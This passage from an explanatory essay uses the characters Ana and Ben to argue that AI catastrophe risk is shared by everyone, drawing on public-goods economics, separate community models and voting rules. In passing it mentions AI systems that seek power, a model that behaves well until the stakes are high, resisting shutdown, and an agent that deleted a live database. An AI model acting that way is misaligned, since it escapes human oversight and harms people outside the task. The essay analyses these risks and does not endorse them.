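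According to Korinek and Balwit, direct alignment mostly needs better implementation, and prompts, steering and adapters can all help with that. Social alignment usually needs governance, because the interests of the individual and the group conflict. They discuss social norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems themselves. For simplicity, they use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, but with a shared model these are different parties. The company trains the weights and the customer chooses the settings, so a rule aimed only at customers would miss most of what determines the common-cause risk.

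Personalized alignment would still lower every cᵢ that comes from misalignment if it made models pursue their users' real wishes more reliably, including the wish not to be killed by AI. Everyone would benefit, not only the people with the best-fitting assistants.

### Preparing for the worst

Ana could object that she can protect herself without changing R. She might store food and water, keep some cash, learn first aid and move to a remote island. Her exposure, the probability that she herself suffers the catastrophe, is more exactly

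exposureᵢ = R · hᵢ

where hᵢ is the probability that person i comes to serious harm if a catastrophe happens. So far h has been one for everybody, as it would be in human extinction. In a bounded catastrophe it may be lower, and people can influence it. If 0.9 percentage points of a 1% risk came from bounded catastrophes, and Ana's preparations halved her chance of harm in those, her exposure would fall to 0.45% + 0.1%, or 0.55%. That is as large a reduction as she would get if half of all users cut their contributions tenfold.

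This objection shows that people can affect their own exposure to some degree. It gives much less support to the idea that they can choose their risk through an AI system's settings, because the food and the island would protect Ana equally well if she had the most reckless assistant in the world. Permissions are a partial exception. If a misaligned model began to empty the bank accounts it controlled, Ana would keep her savings and Ben might lose his. But if enough people lost their savings, Ana's bank could fail. Nothing she can store would protect her from strict loss of control.

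The experts in the Delphi study also expected harm to fall unevenly. Across the 24 risks, they rated the information, finance and national security sectors as the most vulnerable, and sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and hotels, as less vulnerable. So for catastrophes short of the worst, R is better understood as a shared probability that one happens than as each person's chance of being hurt by it.

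### Harms that stay local

Many losses of control will never become catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes individual and local risks, which remain contained, from catastrophic risks, which it defines as affecting about a tenth of the world's population, and existential risks, from which humanity never recovers. Most incidents so far have been contained. Premise 2 is false for harms such as deleted files, and personal settings work for these harms much as they do for bad tax advice.

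A local harm can fall on someone other than the person who chose the settings, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A harm can also be a public bad within a limited area. If a misaligned system shut down one city's power supply, everyone there would lose electricity, whatever their assistants' settings, while people elsewhere would keep theirs. Residents could lower their exposure by moving away, but only if they knew beforehand that their city was at risk.

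Small failures may also be useful warnings. Blomquist and colleagues observe that nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed from national or regional responses to particular accidents before international standards followed, and they expect many AI safety problems to appear locally first. People can learn from accidents this way only if the early ones are survivable and people recognize what went wrong. A model that behaves well until the stakes are high might not cause any small accidents first.

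How far a harm spreads can depend more on where the model is working than on what it does. One of the Delphi experts recalled a story about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database, at a cost of perhaps thousands of dollars, and then imagined the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records. The people who gave the agent access to the company's database also bore the loss. The aviation authority could prevent the damage by withholding access, but the stranded passengers would have had no say in that decision.

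## Whether separate models for separate groups would restore choice

To test whether Ana's difficulty comes from sharing a model with Ben, suppose that people who disagree about the danger use separate models. Ten communities each train a model from scratch and decide how much risk to accept. Ana joins one of nine cautious communities, each of which tests its model for years and keeps the probability that it ever causes a global catastrophe to 0.1%. Ben's community, the tenth, releases its model quickly and accepts a 5% probability. Ana and Ben now use different weights with different dispositions, so premise 1 is false.

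Premise 2 is still true, so the world escapes only if none of the ten models causes a catastrophe. If the models fail independently,

R = 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 5.9%

Ana's community chose a risk of 0.1% and Ben's chose 5%, but both face 5.9%. Assuming independence makes little difference here, because however the failures are connected, R must be between 5%, the risk from Ben's model alone, and 5.9%, the sum of all ten models' risks.

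Each community has gained control of its own contribution, and if Ben's model wrecks its users' files, nobody in Ana's community loses anything. But Ana's community can do little about R through its own model. Scrapping that model would lower R only to about 5.8%. Paying Ben's community to cut its risk from 5% to 4% would lower R to about 4.9%, a reduction roughly ten times as large. This might not be expensive. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers need stronger incentives to use them.

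### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways people's efforts can combine to produce a public good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the walls of a city, where xᵢ is the effort of person i. The last column of the table assumes that people look after their own interests.

| Rule | What protects the city | Formula | Who determines how safe it is |
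|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One wall, whose strength depends on everyone's work | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Whoever gains most from safety relative to its cost |
| Weakest link | One wall, which is only as good as its lowest point | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Whoever gains least relative to its cost |
| Best shot | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Whoever gains most relative to its cost |

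The ten models combine features of the sum and weakest-link rules. R is close to the sum of the ten contributions, so every community's care affects it. But when efforts add up, a hard-working builder can make up for a lazy one. Ana's community can't make up for Ben's by training its own model more carefully, because its contribution can't fall below zero and Ben's 5% would remain. In this respect, Ben's model is more like a gap in the wall. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as extremes and also studies milder "weaker-link" cases, which seem to fit the ten models better.

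In theory, people should free ride least under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can leave the work to others, and most under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirms this with experiments. This result is only mildly encouraging for Ana, because Ben's community may not be free riding. It sincerely thinks the danger is small, so it sees little benefit in caution, and under the weakest-link rule the community that sees the least benefit sets the level of caution for everyone.

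Adding communities makes this worse. Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a large group is more likely than a small one to include someone very careless. If each community has a one-in-ten chance of being as relaxed as Ben's, the probability that at least one is that relaxed is 65% with ten communities and more than 99% with fifty.

### One model that protects everyone

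Ana would be much better off under the best-shot rule. Suppose one cautious community used its model to watch the other nine, repair the software flaws they might exploit and stop a catastrophe once it had begun. If it succeeded nine times in ten, the risk from those nine would fall from about 5.8% to about 0.6%. Adding the protecting model's own 0.1% risk would bring R to about 0.7%.

The protector would have to be ready before the dangerous model was, and it would probably need similar capabilities. Defence would also have to be affordable. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The attacker gives up if the ratio of the defender's costs to its stakes is low enough compared with the attacker's ratio. Otherwise, the attacks continue and the defender must make its maximum effort.

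A model that can only write drafts can't stop another model, so the protector would need access to other communities' computers and the authority to shut their systems down. Ana won't give her own assistant even far weaker permissions. If these powers raised the protector's risk from 0.1% to 5%, R would be about 5.5%, and nearly all the benefit would be gone.

Somebody would also have to pay for the protection, although everyone else could enjoy it for free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a few powerful states might pay, because they may form what economists call a "privileged group", meaning they have enough resources, and enough to gain, to provide a public good whatever others do. But great powers that act separately may also speed up the race between them.

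Even with a successful protector, Ana and Ben would face the same 0.7% risk, and the community that ran the protector would have chosen it for them.

### The case for a patchwork

Some researchers favour many differently fitted AI systems for reasons unrelated to individual risk levels. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, doubt that people would ever agree on one set of values, however much they knew and however long they talked. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a quilt. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are courts, customs and habits of compromise. They want communities to shape the AI systems they use, with authority divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

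Proponents of separate models argue that a single system becomes bland when it has to suit every setting. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support. Proponents also worry about stability, because people may resist a system that imposes someone else's values on them.

Their argument about catastrophe is more relevant to Ana. They expect some AI systems to seek power and think it may be impossible to train this tendency out of every system. They would rather strengthen the institutions that monitor and punish abuses of power, so that no person, group or AI system can dominate the rest. This challenges an assumption behind the 5.9% figure, that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

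Suppose ten communities train their models independently, and each model has a 5% chance of being badly misaligned. Suppose also that the other communities can contain the misaligned models unless there are too many of them.

| Misaligned models needed for a catastrophe | R with ten independent models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 0.0003% |

If everyone shared one model with the same 5% chance of misalignment, and misalignment meant catastrophe, R would be 5%. Ten models are therefore eight times as dangerous as one if a single failure is enough for catastrophe, but much safer if it takes three or more. The second case is the best argument for separate models, but nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

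The low figures also assume that the models fail independently, which matters much more here than in the first example. If all ten communities copied a training method with a hidden flaw, their models could fail together, and R could return to 5%. Leibo and colleagues say that a patchwork could grow from one generic base model, whose provider would maintain the fundamental safety guardrails while others adapted the model to each setting. This would be much cheaper than training ten models from scratch, but the communities' models would again share most of their weights.

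They accept that preventing human extinction may matter more than anything else, but they think AI safety researchers have neglected two obstacles to working together on it. The first, the "start-up problem", is that people agree on the goal only while it is vague. Any actual plan has to specify who must make which sacrifices now and what kind of future is worth protecting, and some cultures value sacred things above survival. The second is that people may hold back because they fear others won't join. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, suggests that developers could credibly assure one another that they are not building overly risky systems, and could commit to sharing the benefits so that winning the race matters less.

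The "free-rider problem", which Musgrave described for public services, arises once a plan is running. Both problems show how hard it would be for Ana and Ben to agree on a level of risk, but neither lets them have different levels.

### Who else a system affects

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also calls for many AI systems serving different purposes. It proposes aligning each system with norms for its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without endangering other people.

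If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great loss in each party running its own system, as long as the systems hardly affect anyone else. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system substantially harms outsiders, and then they hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. By this test, Ana and Ben can safely disagree about how formally an assistant should write, but not about whether it may resist being switched off.

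*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether competition between AI companies can serve every user well even if no company shares its users' aims. Companies first commit to how their AI systems will converse. Each user then chooses a company, asks questions and acts on the answers. In the personalized version, a company can commit to different behaviour for each user, whereas in the anonymous version it must offer everyone the same.

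An example adapted from their proof shows how personalization can help. Ana and Ben have the same illness, and two companies, each with its own motives, know which of 100 treatments cures it. A patient scores 1 for taking the right treatment, 0 for a wrong one and 0.02 for taking none. A random guess scores 0.01 on average, so a patient who knows nothing takes none.

| | Gets 0.25 if | Gets 0.75 if |
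|---|---|---|
| Company A | Ana takes the right treatment | Ben takes none |
| Company B | Ben takes the right treatment | Ana takes none |

Suppose each company must tell both patients the same thing. If both companies stay silent, each company gets 0.75 and each patient scores 0.02. A company that revealed the answer would cure both patients but get only 0.25, so neither company has a reason to speak. If the companies can talk to each patient privately, company A gains by telling Ana the answer and company B gains by telling Ben, so both patients score 1.

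The general theorem requires each company's payoff to be roughly a sum of parts, one for each user. For each user, some combination of the companies' parts, using no negative weights, must also roughly match that user's interests. If these conditions hold and the models are personalized, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information those companies share. Collina and colleagues tested these conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies. The condition for the personalized case held approximately, and the fit improved with more companies.

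However, the theorem leaves out the kind of harm that matters in a loss of control. User i's welfare is uᵢ(aᵢ, y), where aᵢ is her own action and y is a random state of the world. The formula does not include what Ben does or which model he uses. This simplification is reasonable for medical advice, but it amounts to assuming that premise 2 is false.

Accounting for a catastrophe would require another term in each user's welfare, such as −D · R(m₁, …, mₙ), where D is the loss that user would suffer and mᵢ is the model that person i uses. The proof would then fail, because it assumes that changing one user's model doesn't affect anyone else's results.

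Competition could even raise the risk. Suppose a company can offer Ben a model worth $50 more to him than his current one, but which adds one in 100 million to R. As before, his own share of that risk costs him only ten cents, so he accepts, and a company that refuses to offer such a model loses him as a customer.

Collina and colleagues prove that, with personalization, existing users keep their guarantees when someone with completely different preferences joins the market. But with a shared model, everyone's risk of catastrophe rises from 0.9% to 5.9% when Ben's community joins the nine cautious ones.

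### Ways to decide together

Ana and Ben can't have different levels of risk, so they need a way to settle on one. They could adopt the strictest level that anybody insists on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider similar rules for other disputes, such as giving copyright holders a veto or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They also think that if one person finds a mask inconvenient but could make another severely ill by not wearing it, the illness should count for more. By the same reasoning, Ana's life should count for more than Ben's convenience.

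But Ben may lose more than convenience if the delayed model would have helped cure a disease he has, and Ana would lose that benefit too. Among eight billion people, somebody would surely accept no risk at all, so giving everyone a veto could rule out advanced AI completely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sympathetic to standards that nobody can reasonably reject. Such standards would avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on what is reasonable.

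People could also vote, but the result may depend on the voting rule. Suppose that 100 people choose between a strict, a moderate and a loose limit on risk. From best to worst, 55 of them rank the limits loose, moderate, strict, and the other 45 rank them moderate, strict, loose. If people vote only for their favourite, the loose limit wins. Under the Borda rule, each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. The moderate limit then wins with 145 points, against 110 for the loose limit and 45 for the strict one.

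*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable. The rule is also close to what developers already do, because the standard way of learning from people's comparisons of answers would, under idealized conditions, rank the answers exactly as the Borda rule does. But the people who compare the answers are not asked how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

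The rule is easy to manipulate by adding near-copies of an option. Suppose somebody adds a second loose limit, almost identical to the original, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four options, people give three, two, one and no points, and the original loose limit now beats the moderate one by 210 points to 190, even though nobody has changed their mind about risk.

Under any voting rule, the losing side has to live with the result. If the limit is too strict for Ben, he goes without some benefits until he can persuade people to relax it. Ana faces a risk she considers intolerable if the limit is too loose, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to tighten it.

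Governments are more likely to negotiate a limit than to hold a worldwide vote, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favours coalitions over single companies or countries for dealing with most AI risks. Under a compromise, Ana would probably get less safety than she wants and Ben less speed. The least careful developers would also have to take part, because an agreement among only the nine cautious communities would leave R above 5%.

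Varian's analysis suggests how to enforce such an agreement. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone needs to be careful, but if one party has to pay for every failure, the others expect full compensation and have no reason to be careful. A standard of due care works better. Anyone who meets the standard owes nothing if the system fails, and anyone who falls short pays for the others' losses. But nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so regulators would have to check developers' precautions beforehand.

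Communities could also compensate each other in advance. If Ana's community paid Ben's to be more careful, the cautious would pay more than the confident for the same safety, as under Lindahl prices, and Ben's community would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of caution. Alternatively, Ben's community could pay everyone else for the risk it imposes on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that compensation for harm can make an agreement fair even when the agreement doesn't benefit everybody.

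Ben's community could afford to pay everyone only if the risk were very small. If each life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost the community $10 a person, or about $80 billion. One percentage point would cost $100,000 a person, or $800 trillion, which is several times what the world produces in a year. The payment also wouldn't reduce the risk to Ana, and she might not accept that risk at any price.

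None of these arrangements requires Ana and Ben to have the same assistant. Within the common limit, each could still choose their assistant's tone, what it remembers and whether it asks before sending an e-mail. The hard cases are settings that seem personal but may affect everyone. For example, letting an agent work unattended for days may simply be convenient for Ben with one model, but add substantially to R with the next.
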